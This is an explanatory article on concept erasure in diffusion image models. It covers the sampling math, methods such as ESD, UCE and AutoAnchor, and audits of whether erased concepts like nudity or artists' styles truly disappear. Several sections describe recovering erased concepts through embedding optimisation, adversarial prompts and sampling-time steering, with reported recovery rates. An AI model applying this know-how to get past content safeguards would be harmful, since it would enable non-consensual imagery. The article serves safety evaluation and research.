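# Does robust concept erasure in diffusion models require more than redirecting the sampling trajectory?

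## How diffusion models make images and what it means to erase a concept

Concept erasure means changing a trained image-generating model so that it stops producing a chosen concept but keeps its other abilities. The concept may be an object, a painter's style, a person's likeness or a type of content such as nudity. Most of the research concerns diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many small steps. At each step, a neural network computes a direction and the unfinished image moves that way. The sequence of unfinished images is called the sampling trajectory.

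Many erasure methods retrain the network so that, when a prompt names the concept, these directions lead to something else. Some researchers argued in October 2025 that most erasure does no more than this. If they are right, whether any such method can withstand a user who steers the sampling path back toward the concept depends on what the path consists of and which parts of it the user can access.

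### From noise to image

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the training recipe that later models build on. Take a clean image $x_0$, draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The step number $t$ runs from 0 (the clean image) to $T$ (practically pure noise), and $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 along the way. Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, receives the noisy image and the step number and estimates the noise. The training loss is the average squared error of that estimate:

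$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2$$

A network that estimates the noise also estimates the clean image, because the mixing formula can be solved for $x_0$. *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) shows formally that minimising the error in the noise also minimises the error in the clean image. At any given step, the two squared errors differ only by the factor $(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$. Editing the noise prediction therefore also changes the network's current estimate of the finished image.

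The predicted noise also approximates, up to sign and scale, the gradient of the log-probability of noisy images, so removing it moves the state towards more probable images. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on the theory, treats predicting noise and estimating this gradient as two historical routes to one class of model.

Stable Diffusion, the open-weight model family at the centre of erasure research, does all this on a compressed version of the image. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first train an autoencoder. Its encoder shrinks an image to a smaller array, the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into an image in one pass. The diffusion process runs entirely on latents, which takes much less computation, and $x_0$ in the formulas stands for a latent. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive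 Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, sort erasure methods by the component they modify, and the decoder is not one of them. A latent that encodes the concept therefore still decodes into a picture of it after erasure, but erasure changes whether the sampling trajectory reaches such a latent.

To make an image, the sampler draws pure noise $x_T$ and repeats one step until it arrives at $x_0$. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, give the step in a form that covers both common kinds of sampler:

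$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \sigma_t z$$

$$\text{where}\quad \hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the current state and $x_{t-1}$ is the next, slightly cleaner one. $\hat{x}_0$ is the current estimate of the finished image, found by subtracting the predicted noise from $x_t$ and rescaling. The first term scales that estimate to the next noise level. The second adds back most of the predicted noise, because the next state should be only slightly less noisy. In the last term, $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much of it the sampler adds.

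If $\sigma_t$ is zero at every step, the last term vanishes and the sampler is deterministic, so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same image. A particular positive choice of $\sigma_t$ gives the stochastic sampler of Ho and colleagues, which uses the same trained network. Song and colleagues found that their deterministic sampler could skip most of the steps and produce good images 10 to 50 times faster. They also found that images generated from the same starting noise with different numbers of steps shared high-level features, so the starting noise alone determines much of what the image will contain.

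The finished image depends on the weights, the starting noise, any noise added during sampling, and the prompt. Weight editing changes only the weights, and whoever runs the sampler chooses the rest. Each step starts from the previous step's output, so a small early change, whether from the weights or the starting noise, can greatly alter the finished image.

### Models that predict a velocity

Newer models often predict a velocity where older ones predict noise. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes training a network to predict the speed and direction of a point as it moves from noise to data over continuous time. Rectified flow, a closely related formulation, also trains the network to predict a velocity by regressing it onto a target direction (*Image Generation Models*, a technical history, 2026).

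Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, use straight lines:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

with $t=0$ for data and $t=1$ for noise (Lipman and colleagues count the other way). The velocity along such a line is $\epsilon - x_0$, and that difference is the training target. To sample with a step of size $\Delta$, one computes $x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\,v_\theta(x_t,t)$, where $v_\theta$ is the predicted velocity.

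The sampled path still curves somewhat because many training lines pass through the same noisy point, and the network learns the average velocity there. Lipman and colleagues caution that an optimal path for each image does not make the whole flow optimal. Straight lines also don't guarantee a better model. Esser and colleagues trained 61 formulations on each of two datasets, and plain rectified flow had a worse average rank (5.67) than ordinary noise prediction with a linear schedule (2.88). Rectified flow ranked first, with an average rank of 1.54, only after they concentrated training on the middle of the path, where the prediction is hardest.

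Despite the change of target, the two kinds of network output the same information in different coordinates. Given $x_t$ and $v_\theta$, the estimate of the clean image is $x_t - t\,v_\theta$ and the estimate of the noise is $x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$. An erasure method that redirects one kind of network therefore has a counterpart that redirects the other.

### How the prompt steers the path

A text encoder, typically that of CLIP (a model trained to match images with captions), converts the prompt into a list of vectors called embeddings. In Stable Diffusion these enter the denoising network through cross-attention layers, which compute

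$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the image, one for each region. The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Each region's query is compared with every word's key, and the closer the match, the more of that word's value is added to the region.

Cross-attention and self-attention layers both help a diffusion model depict a concept. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, an influential early erasure paper, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) generated two similar pictures of a car, one from a prompt containing the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. The cross-attention layers responded to the car only when the prompt named it, while the self-attention layers, in which parts of the image attend to one another, contributed to the car's features in both cases.

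Stable Diffusion 3 joins text and image into a single sequence, with separate weights for each, and lets information flow in both directions instead of only from text to image. A method built to edit cross-attention matrices must be adapted to work on such a model.

Most samplers then amplify the prompt's effect with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they replace the prompt with a blank at random, so that one network learns to predict both with and without it. During sampling they run the network both ways and combine the results:

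guided prediction = unconditional + $w$ × (conditional − unconditional)

At $w=0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $w=1$ the sampler uses the ordinary conditional prediction. Larger values push the result past the conditional prediction, which makes images more typical of the prompt and less varied. For example, if the unconditional prediction for one coordinate of the latent is 0.2 and the conditional prediction is 0.5, then $w=5$ gives a guided prediction of 0.2 + 5 × 0.3 = 1.7. (Ho and Salimans write the same formula with a weight one lower.) A negative $w$ pushes away from the concept, and the method of Gandikota and colleagues trains the model's parameters to produce a prediction of this kind.

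The prompt affects the image only through the bracketed term. If retraining makes the conditional and unconditional predictions equal for the word "car", that term is zero and the model draws whatever it would have drawn without a prompt. But this retraining need not change the network's predictions at an intermediate state in which a car has already half formed, which raises the suspicion that it only redirects the sampling trajectory.

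### Why developers edit the weights

In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues gave several reasons for erasing concepts from image models. People were using the models to make deepfake pornography without the subjects' consent. The models could also imitate living artists named in a prompt, and some artists had sued. Another lawsuit concerned copyrighted and trademarked symbols.

The obvious remedy is a filter that inspects each finished image. The first Stable Diffusion release included one, but anyone could switch it off because the code and weights were public. Retraining on filtered data avoids that weakness but takes a lot of compute. Gandikota and colleagues put the training of Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data without explicit images at 150,000 GPU-hours. By their count, this still left 417 images with exposed body parts over a set of 4,703 prompts, down from 796. Editing the weights of an existing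 model seemed better because it takes little compute and leaves no filter to switch off. Gandikota and colleagues claimed that a user could not circumvent their edit even with access to the weights, but later audits did not support this.

The question is hard to answer partly because "erased" can mean different things. For Kim and Qi, the goal is that the model produces no image typical of the concept when given a prompt that includes it. A model can meet that standard through redirection alone, meaning that its predictions lead away from the concept. Removal is a stricter standard, which requires the edited model to be no better at producing the concept than a held-out model, one of the same kind trained from the start without the concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between "guidance-based avoidance" and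 "destruction-based removal", though it defines the second by a lower likelihood of generating the concept and does not compare against a held-out model.

### Four levels of access

Whether the difference matters in practice depends on what a person trying to recover the concept can control.

| Level | What the person can change | Hosted service | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | The words | Open to users | Open to users |
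| Embeddings | The vectors that the text encoder would normally supply | Operator can deny it | Open to users |
| Whole sampler, fixed weights | Starting noise, conditioning, guidance and intermediate states | Operator can deny it | Open to users |
| Weights | The network itself | Operator can deny it | Open to users |

Some methods show weaknesses even at the first level. The benchmark *EMMA* (2025) tested five erasure methods on objects, celebrities, art styles, explicit content and copyrighted material, and found that they struggled when a prompt referred to the concept only indirectly. Embeddings allow more possible inputs than prompts do, since a vector need not correspond to any word.

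At the third level, a person can try to steer the sampling trajectory back to the erased concept by searching over everything in the sampling formula except $\theta$. This is called sampling-time optimisation. Kim and Qi call access to the diffusion model's internals rare in practice. That is fair for a hosted service, whose operator can keep the sampler on its own machines, but wrong for an open-weight release, where everyone who downloads the model has that access. Open-weight releases were the original reason for editing weights.

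People who download a model can also retrain its weights. The third level is still a more informative test than retraining, which can teach the model the concept again. If the concept returns after retraining, we therefore learn little about what the erasure had left behind.

### Four measures and their weaknesses

Classifier accuracy is the share of generated images in which a separate image classifier detects the erased concept. Lu and colleagues use one classifier for objects and another for artistic styles. However, a classifier may detect the concept in an optimised image even when a person would not see it. Ho and Salimans raised this concern about an older form of guidance that followed a classifier's gradient. They compared that method to an adversarial attack on the classifier.

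The CLIP score is the similarity that CLIP assigns to an image and a text. Researchers want it low when the text names the erased concept and high when the text is an unrelated prompt. It measures general resemblance and can disagree with a classifier. In tests with plain prompts, Lu and colleagues measured a CLIP score of 24.3 and a classifier accuracy of 0.6% for gradient ascent, which trains the model directly against the concept. UCE, which edits cross-attention weights, scored 22.4 and 4.4%. UCE therefore erased better according to CLIP, but gradient ascent erased better according to the classifier. Agreement between the measures can also mislead. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses CLIP as its object classifier, so its accuracy figures are not an independent check on a CLIP score. A good average score on everyday captions may also hide damage to concepts close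 to the erased one, so *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) adds a separate measure for neighbouring concepts, such as "camera" after the erasure of "gun".

The recovery rate is the share of attempts to bring back an erased concept that succeed, as judged by a classifier that detects the concept. Papers usually call it attack success rate. Kim and Qi's "erasure success rate" also counts detections, so despite its name, a lower value means better erasure. A recovery rate means little without the search budget, which is how many images and gradient steps, and how much outside information, the attempt may use. For the same UCE edits, Lu and colleagues recovered the concept in 71.2% of cases by optimising an embedding and in 26.8% with an adversarial prompt search.

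Researchers usually report image quality as the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a neural network extracts from a set of generated images with those of a reference set. A lower score is better. The choice of reference set affects the score considerably. Ho and colleagues reported an FID of 3.17 for their model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, when they used the training images as the reference, and 5.24 when they used the test images. A gap of a point or two between two erasure papers is therefore no evidence of a difference in quality unless both used the same reference images.

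## Erasure that redirects the model's predictions

Many redirection methods build on ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023. ESD needs only the name of a concept, without any images. It fine-tunes Stable Diffusion for 1,000 steps so that the model's prediction for that name is steered away from the concept. Later methods also give the name a new prediction, but they changed what that prediction is, which layers to edit or how to compute the edit.

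### The ESD target

Gandikota and colleagues start from the distribution of images they would like the model to have, one in which images that show the concept are rarer:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{*}(x)}{P_{*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $P_{*}(x)$ is the probability of image $x$ under the original model, $P_{*}(c\mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ shows the concept $c$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule lets us replace $P_{*}(c\mid x)$ with $P_{*}(x\mid c)\,P(c)/P_{*}(x)$. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to $x$ eliminates the constants and leaves

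$$\nabla\log P_{*}(x) - \eta\,\bigl[\nabla\log P_{*}(x\mid c) - \nabla\log P_{*}(x)\bigr]$$

The predicted noise approximates each of these gradients up to the same sign and scale, so the noise predictions combine in the same way:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{*}(x_t,t) - \eta\,\bigl[\epsilon_{*}(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{*}(x_t,t)\bigr]$$

where $\epsilon_{*}$ is a frozen copy of the original network and a missing $c$ means a blank prompt. This is classifier-free guidance with $w=-\eta$.

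Suppose a noise prediction has only two coordinates. At some intermediate state, the frozen network predicts (1, 0) with a blank prompt and (1, 2) with the prompt "church", so the word contributes (0, 2). With $\eta=1$ the target is (1, 0) − (0, 2) = (1, −2), and with $\eta=3$ it is (1, −6). The first coordinate stays at 1 because the word does not affect it.

The formula doesn't guarantee that a sensible image lies in the direction of (1, −2). *All but One* (2023), a later erasure paper, observes that ESD tends to map erased concepts to completely unrelated ones. The target also depends on (0, 2), the concept's own contribution. To match the target at many different states, the edited network must still compute where the concept lies, even if only to move away from it.

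At each training step, the edited network first denoises random noise part of the way under the prompt $c$, which gives a state $x_t$. The frozen copy then predicts the noise at $x_t$ twice, with the prompt and without it, and the formula combines the two predictions into a target. Finally, an optimiser adjusts the edited weights to reduce the squared error, which *FlowErase-RL* (2026), a paper that still uses ESD as a baseline, writes as

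$$L_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\text{target}} \bigr\rVert^2$$

### What the loss leaves alone

The derivation describes a change to the distribution of all images, but the loss applies the target only to $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)$, the prediction for one prompt. Even a perfect fit would make the concept rarer only among images the model generates for that prompt. The loss has no term for the edited network's predictions on any other prompt, including the blank one.

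Training also covers only the states that the edited network itself reaches when prompted with $c$, and these contain less and less of the concept as erasure proceeds. A state with a half-formed church, reached in some other way, may seldom occur in training, so the network's prediction there depends on how far the edit generalises.

This kind of erasure generalises to some extent beyond the words it was trained on, because all prompts and states share the same weights. Gandikota and colleagues erased five paraphrases of "Eiffel Tower", such as "Parisian Iron Lady", each from a separate copy of the model, and then generated 100 images from prompts that named the tower directly. The original model had drawn the tower in 79 of them, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average, about half as many.

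ESD also gave mixed results on object classes. Across ten classes, it lowered the average share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object from 78.2% to 12.6%. The share fell from 99.6% to 0.4% for French horns, but only from 73.8% to 54.2% for churches, where the edited model no longer generated crosses but still generated the buildings.

### Which layers to edit

Gandikota and colleagues trained two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u changes only the rest, including self-attention.

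When used to erase Van Gogh's style, ESD-u also removed aspects of it from other artists' styles, while ESD-x had little effect unless the prompt named Van Gogh. The ESD paper therefore recommends ESD-x for styles. In a user study, 13 participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that an image came from the same artist as five real works. The average rating was 3.85 for real works by the artist, 3.21 for the original model's imitations and 1.12 for images from ESD-x.

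"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" recommends ESD-u for nudity because many prompts that produce nude images never mention nudity. With $\eta=1$, ESD-u reduced the number of images with exposed body parts by 83%, to 134, far fewer than the retrained Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced on the same prompts. A larger $\eta$ erased more but did more damage to images of ordinary objects.

*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) disputes that erasing nudity requires changing these layers. It suggests that the negative-guidance target may be the problem, because other methods that push away from nudity in the same way also had trouble reducing it. If so, a better target might help more than choosing different layers.

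### Steering towards an anchor

ESD specifies what to avoid but not what to draw instead. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) has the user supply an anchor, a substitute concept broader than the erased one or similar to it. For instance, "cat" can replace "Grumpy Cat", and "painting" can replace "Van Gogh painting".

They minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the images the model draws for the anchor and those it draws for the erased concept. In practice this means matching the two noise predictions:

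$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\,w_t\,\lVert \text{sg}(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,a,t)) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) \rVert\,\bigr]$$

Here $a$ is a prompt for the anchor, $c$ is the same prompt with the erased concept put in, and $w_t$ weights the steps. The operator sg makes the optimiser treat the anchor's prediction as fixed. In the two-coordinate example, if the model predicts (2, 1) for "building", (2, 1) becomes the target for "church". Unlike (1, −2), this target is a prediction the model already makes for an ordinary prompt.

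To erase Grumpy Cat, Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats, generated 1,000 images from them, and trained the model on those images with "cat" changed to "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts. Training took about five minutes per concept. On eight targeted prompts that had made Stable Diffusion reproduce known training images, the method cut the share of near copies from 60.1% to 0.3%. They also tried maximising the training loss on the unwanted concept, but this damaged related concepts more and produced noisy images with longer training.

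The anchor changes what the model generates in place of the erased concept, but it does not widen the set of states that the loss covers. Kumari and colleagues made their training states by adding noise to images of the anchor, so the network was trained on ordinary cats labelled "Grumpy Cat". After they erased Van Gogh this way, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced the painting. They also tested a variant that takes its states from images of the erased concept. It did slightly worse on objects and slightly better on styles, and it erased famous paintings that the main version had missed. The evidence for the paintings consists of sample images, but it suggests that the choice of training states affects what an edit can erase.

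Kumari and colleagues claimed less for their method than Gandikota and colleagues did for ESD. Kumari's group warned that anyone with access to the model's weights could reintroduce the concept, and that other users might still find a prompt that brings it back.

### Editing cross-attention in closed form

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, dispense with gradient descent. Their method, UCE, calculates new cross-attention weights directly in less than a minute. It edits the matrices that compute keys and values from the text, and replaces each such matrix $W_{\text{old}}$ with the matrix $W$ that minimises

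$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i - v_i^{*}\rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j - W_{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

$E$ is the set of concepts to erase and $P$ the set to preserve. The target $v_i^{*}$ is the old matrix's output for the anchor, which might be "art" for a named artist or a blank prompt for nudity. The first sum moves the outputs for erased concepts to those of their anchors, and the second keeps the outputs for preserved concepts unchanged.

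Because the objective is a least-squares problem, setting its derivative to zero gives the solution:

$$W = \Bigl(\sum_{E} v_i^{*}c_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} W_{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{\top}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{E} c_ic_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} c_jc_j^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the embeddings in $E$ and $P$ together span the embedding space. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which describes a sparse variant of this kind of edit, includes a third term in the objective to guarantee that they do.

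A special case makes the effect easier to see. Suppose the embeddings are perpendicular unit vectors that span the space, and we erase only one of them, $c$. The solution then reduces to

$$W = W_{\text{old}} + (v^{*} - W_{\text{old}}c)\,c^{\top}$$

For any embedding $e$, the new matrix adds the shift $v^{*}-W_{\text{old}}c$ in proportion to the overlap between $e$ and $c$. It therefore maps $c$ to the anchor $v^{*}$. An embedding that evokes the same concept but overlaps little with $c$ produces almost the same output as before.

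UCE's objective uses no images. UCE also leaves the self-attention layers unchanged, and these help generate a concept even when the prompt does not name it. Of the methods discussed so far, UCE is therefore the clearest example of an edit that changes how the model interprets a concept's name without changing its ability to generate the concept.

Its advantage is that it can erase many concepts at once. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased 100 artists at once with little loss of image quality, though quality collapsed at 500. Kim and Qi describe two successors. MACE adds small trained adapters to the cross-attention edit and erases up to 100 concepts, while EMCID makes more than 1,000 edits at once.

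### From Stable Diffusion to Flux

ESD, Ablating Concepts and UCE date from 2023 and were developed on early versions of Stable Diffusion, whose denoising network is a U-Net, a convolutional network with attention layers. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux are transformers that predict a velocity.

ESD's target carries over easily. One replaces each noise prediction with a velocity prediction:

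$$v_{\text{target}} = v_{*}(x_t,t) - \eta\,\bigl[v_{*}(x_t,c,t) - v_{*}(x_t,t)\bigr]$$

Since a velocity can be converted into a noise estimate, a network that matches this velocity also matches ESD's noise target. The two versions of the loss differ only in how they weight each step.

EraseAnything applies this idea to Flux. According to *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), it trains LoRA adapters (small low-rank matrices added to the existing weights) by solving two nested optimisation problems. The lower-level problem combines the velocity form of the ESD loss with a penalty on attention to the words that name the concept. The upper-level problem uses a separate dataset to preserve unrelated concepts. The method adapts ESD to a new architecture, but it still works by redirecting the model's predictions when a prompt names the concept.

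UCE is less well suited to transformers that let text and image exchange information, because its solution assumes that the input to each matrix is a fixed text embedding. In these transformers, the vectors at the text positions change from layer to layer and come to depend on the image, so the least-squares formula holds exactly only where the text enters the network.

Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, argue that training-based methods take too much compute for the largest models and often depend on one architecture. They find that closed-form edits need little compute and are portable, but say they degrade images, especially when a developer makes several in a row. Their own method edits the layer that connects the text encoder to the image network. On Flux, it beat the older methods they tested by up to 21 percentage points in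 removing styles. Their objection about compute is weaker against EraseAnything, because its adapters are much smaller than the model.

### Choosing where the concept should lead

Kumari and colleagues found that their method worked about equally well with "British Shorthair Cat" and "Felidae" (the cat family) as anchors for Grumpy Cat, but both anchors are closely related to Grumpy Cat. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of anchors and found large differences.

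The researchers chose 25 object classes in five groups, such as dogs, vehicles and musical instruments, and generated 500 images per class before and after each erasure. When they redirected "English springer" to a blank prompt, the model got worse at drawing other dog breeds but hardly changed on most other objects. The exceptions were "bell cote" and "oboe", which the original model already drew poorly and which got worse whatever they erased.

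Next they erased one concept from each group seven times, with a different destination each time. A synonym did the least damage to other concepts but also erased the least. Unrelated concepts did as much damage as a blank prompt. Among the other destinations, a closely related concept preserved other concepts best, such as "Clumber spaniel" when the erased concept was "English springer".

Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, searches for such a relative during training:

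$$\min_{\theta'}\;\mathbb{E}_{c}\;\max_{a}\;\Bigl[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c)-\epsilon_{*}(a)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(a)-\epsilon_{*}(a)\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

The inner search picks the anchor $a$ that makes the bracket largest. A large first term means the anchor's original prediction differs from the edited model's prediction for the erased concept, which rules out synonyms. A large second term means the edit has disturbed the anchor, which the researchers take as a sign of a close relative. The outer step then adjusts the weights $\theta'$ to make both terms small. The anchor can also be a weighted mixture of a few words instead of a single word.

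Bui and colleagues give a plausible reason why closely related concepts work well as replacements: redirecting a springer spaniel to another dog should change the weights less than redirecting it to a blank prompt. A smaller change helps preserve other concepts, but it isn't evidence that the spaniel has been removed, and it may leave more of the network's ability to draw the spaniel in place.

### AutoAnchor's geometric argument

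*AutoAnchor* (Wen, Zeng and Ding, July 2026) proposes a geometric explanation for why the destination matters. Realistic images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible latents, and the paper models this part as a smooth surface, the image manifold. A latent in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has $d = 16{,}384$ coordinates, while the paper puts the intrinsic dimension of real-world image data at hundreds to thousands, so at any point on the surface, only a small fraction of directions lead along it.

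They define the update as the difference between the original network's predictions for the erased concept and for its replacement:

$$\Delta = \epsilon_{*}(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{*}(z_t,a,t)$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy latent and a blank prompt takes the place of $a$ in methods without an anchor. They split $\Delta$ into a tangential part, which runs along the manifold, and a normal part $\Delta_N$, which is perpendicular to it. In their account, the tangential part turns one realistic image into another, while the normal part pushes the sampling trajectory towards unrealistic images.

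Their first theorem concerns methods with no anchor or a poorly chosen one. If $d_u$ is the dimension of the part of the manifold that shows the erased concept, then for any margin $\delta$ between 0 and 1

$$\mathbb{P}\!\left(\frac{\lVert\Delta_N\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2} > 1-\frac{d_u}{d}-\delta\right) \ge 1-e^{-d\delta^2/8}$$

With $d_u = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, there is a probability of over 99% that at least 89% of the update's squared length is normal to the manifold. If that is right, almost all of the update is wasted or harmful.

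The second theorem concerns good anchors. Wen and colleagues call an anchor $\zeta$-proximal if, on average, the normal part makes up at most a fraction $\zeta^2$ of the update's squared length. For such an anchor,

$$\mathbb{P}\!\left(\frac{\lVert\Delta_N\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2} \ge \zeta^2+\frac{d_u}{d}+\delta\right) \le e^{-d\delta^2/8}$$

The definition already contains much of this conclusion, since it requires the normal part to be small on average. The theorem adds that the normal part is almost always small. But the proof derives only a much weaker bound, then asserts without proving the concentration needed for the exponential bound.

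### Do updates without a good anchor point in random directions?

The first theorem assumes that, without a good anchor, the update is approximately isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in any direction. A random vector in 16,384 dimensions has only about 6% of its squared length along a given 1,000-dimensional surface. The theorem follows almost immediately from the assumption, so the assumption needs separate evidence.

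Evidence in the ESD paper is hard to reconcile with isotropy. Gandikota and colleagues took the difference between the conditional and blank-prompt predictions, which is the update that Wen and colleagues attribute to methods without an anchor. They amplified it tenfold and passed it through the decoder. The resulting pictures showed recognisable styles, such as Van Gogh's, and other attributes of the concept, which a random direction should not produce. However, the check covered only one sampling step and a few prompts, and the paper gives no figure for the normal share.

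Classifier-free guidance is further evidence. It adds the same difference, often multiplied several times, at every step of ordinary sampling. In practice, this makes images more typical of the prompt, whereas it should ruin them if about nine-tenths of the difference pointed off the manifold at random.

The assumption also conflicts with a proof in *AutoAnchor*'s appendix, where Wen and colleagues split the same update into a true signal and the network's approximation error, and state that the signal is strictly tangent to the manifold. The whole normal part must then come from the error. If the error points in random directions, the normal share is about 85% when the error is three times as long as the signal, but only about 9% when the signal is three times as long as the error. The result thus depends on the error's size relative to the signal, which Wen and colleagues do not measure.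 They list the assumption of strictly isotropic errors as a limitation, but even with isotropic errors, an update with a strong tangential signal would not be isotropic.

So the theorems do not prove that methods without a good anchor leave the manifold. The idea may still help in choosing anchors, but that has to be judged from the experiments.

### AutoAnchor's search and its measured gains

To find a replacement for "Porsche", the method has a language model write ten sentences that contain the word and then suggest substitutes for it. The method keeps the ten most frequent suggestions and groups them by the similarity of their embeddings. Ferrari, BMW, Audi and Mercedes fall into the same group as Porsche, and the method discards that group as too close. It then averages the embeddings of the rest: car, vehicle, motorcycle, truck and convertible. This step discards the kind of closely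 related concept that Bui and colleagues found best for preserving other concepts.

In the second stage, the method adjusts the averaged embedding so that it produces nearly the same cross-attention maps as the erased concept. These maps record which regions of the image respond to which words. The loss is the squared difference between the maps,

$$L_{\text{CA}} = \mathbb{E}\,\sum_{l}\lVert A_l(z_t,t,e_u) - A_l(z_t,t,e_a)\rVert_F^2$$

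where $A_l$ is the map in layer $l$, $e_u$ is the embedding of the erased concept and $e_a$ that of the anchor. A penalty keeps the anchor from drifting too close to the erased concept or too far from it. Matching the maps encourages the anchor to occupy the same place in the picture. The claim that it also keeps the update on the manifold rests on another assumption, which Wen and colleagues themselves call strong.

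AutoAnchor was compared with seven existing methods, mostly built on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the CLIP score for prompts that name the erased concept, where lower means better erasure. CCRT, which erases concepts one after another, had the best score of the seven in each case.

| Erased concept | ESD | CCRT | AutoAnchor | Reduction from CCRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mickey Mouse | 27.22 | 26.04 | 18.77 | 27.9% |
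| Van Gogh's style | 24.94 | 19.33 | 19.02 | 1.6% |
| Nudity | 32.65 | 32.00 | 28.85 | 9.8% |

Wen and colleagues claim an improvement of up to 31.04% over the top baseline, but that figure compares AutoAnchor with ESD on Mickey Mouse. The gain over CCRT is 27.9%, which is still large. The gain for Van Gogh is well within the reported ±5% error margin.

They also inserted the new anchors into the seven existing methods. The average CLIP score for the erased concept fell by 6.30% for Mickey Mouse, 6.28% for Van Gogh and 3.59% for nudity. A few methods account for most of the decrease. CCRT improved by 28% on Mickey Mouse, and without it the average decrease for that concept would be 2.7%. Only seven of the 21 combinations of method and concept improved by more than 5%. Ablating Concepts had one of the clearest gains, with its score for Van Gogh falling from 30.85 to 25.02.

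The second stage seems to matter, since anchors from the first stage alone left the average erasure score for Van Gogh almost unchanged. Scores for unrelated prompts also rose in most cases, and the search added only about 4% to 8% to training time.

These results suggest that a well-chosen anchor can improve erasure on plain prompts and do less damage elsewhere, but they don't show that it makes redirection robust. AutoAnchor's final training loss still changes the prediction for the erased concept's embedding, as Ablating Concepts does. The loss also includes a term that keeps the blank-prompt prediction close to the original model's. Wherever that term covers states with a half-formed Mickey Mouse, it trains the network to keep completing them as before. Wen and colleagues use "robust" mainly to mean stable training and good performance on other concepts, and they don't test whether an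 erased concept can be brought back.

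## What audits find left after erasure

A model that no longer draws a church when prompted for one usually draws a coherent picture of something else. This is weak evidence that the concept was erased because, as Lu and colleagues point out, a diffusion model also draws something coherent when the prompt is a random string of letters. The model may have lost the ability to draw churches, or it may still be able to draw them but no longer do so when prompted with the word "church".

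To tell these cases apart, an auditor has to test for the concept by some means other than prompting with its name. Lu and colleagues tried several such methods on the same set of edited models. They released the study in May 2025 and presented an extended version at the NeurIPS conference that year.

### Avoidance and destruction

By Bayes' rule, the images a model draws for a prompt $c$ follow

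$$p(x\mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c\mid x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the model draws image $x$ without any prompt, and $p(c\mid x)$ measures how well $x$ fits the prompt. An edit can stop the model from drawing churches on request by changing either factor.

In what Lu and colleagues call guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with the second factor, the guidance, so the word "church" no longer leads to pictures of churches, but their probability $p(x)$ stays about the same. Destruction-based removal lowers $p(x)$ for these pictures and leaves the guidance intact. The prompt still pulls the sampling trajectory towards churches, but they are now improbable, so it ends at something nearby, perhaps another kind of old building.

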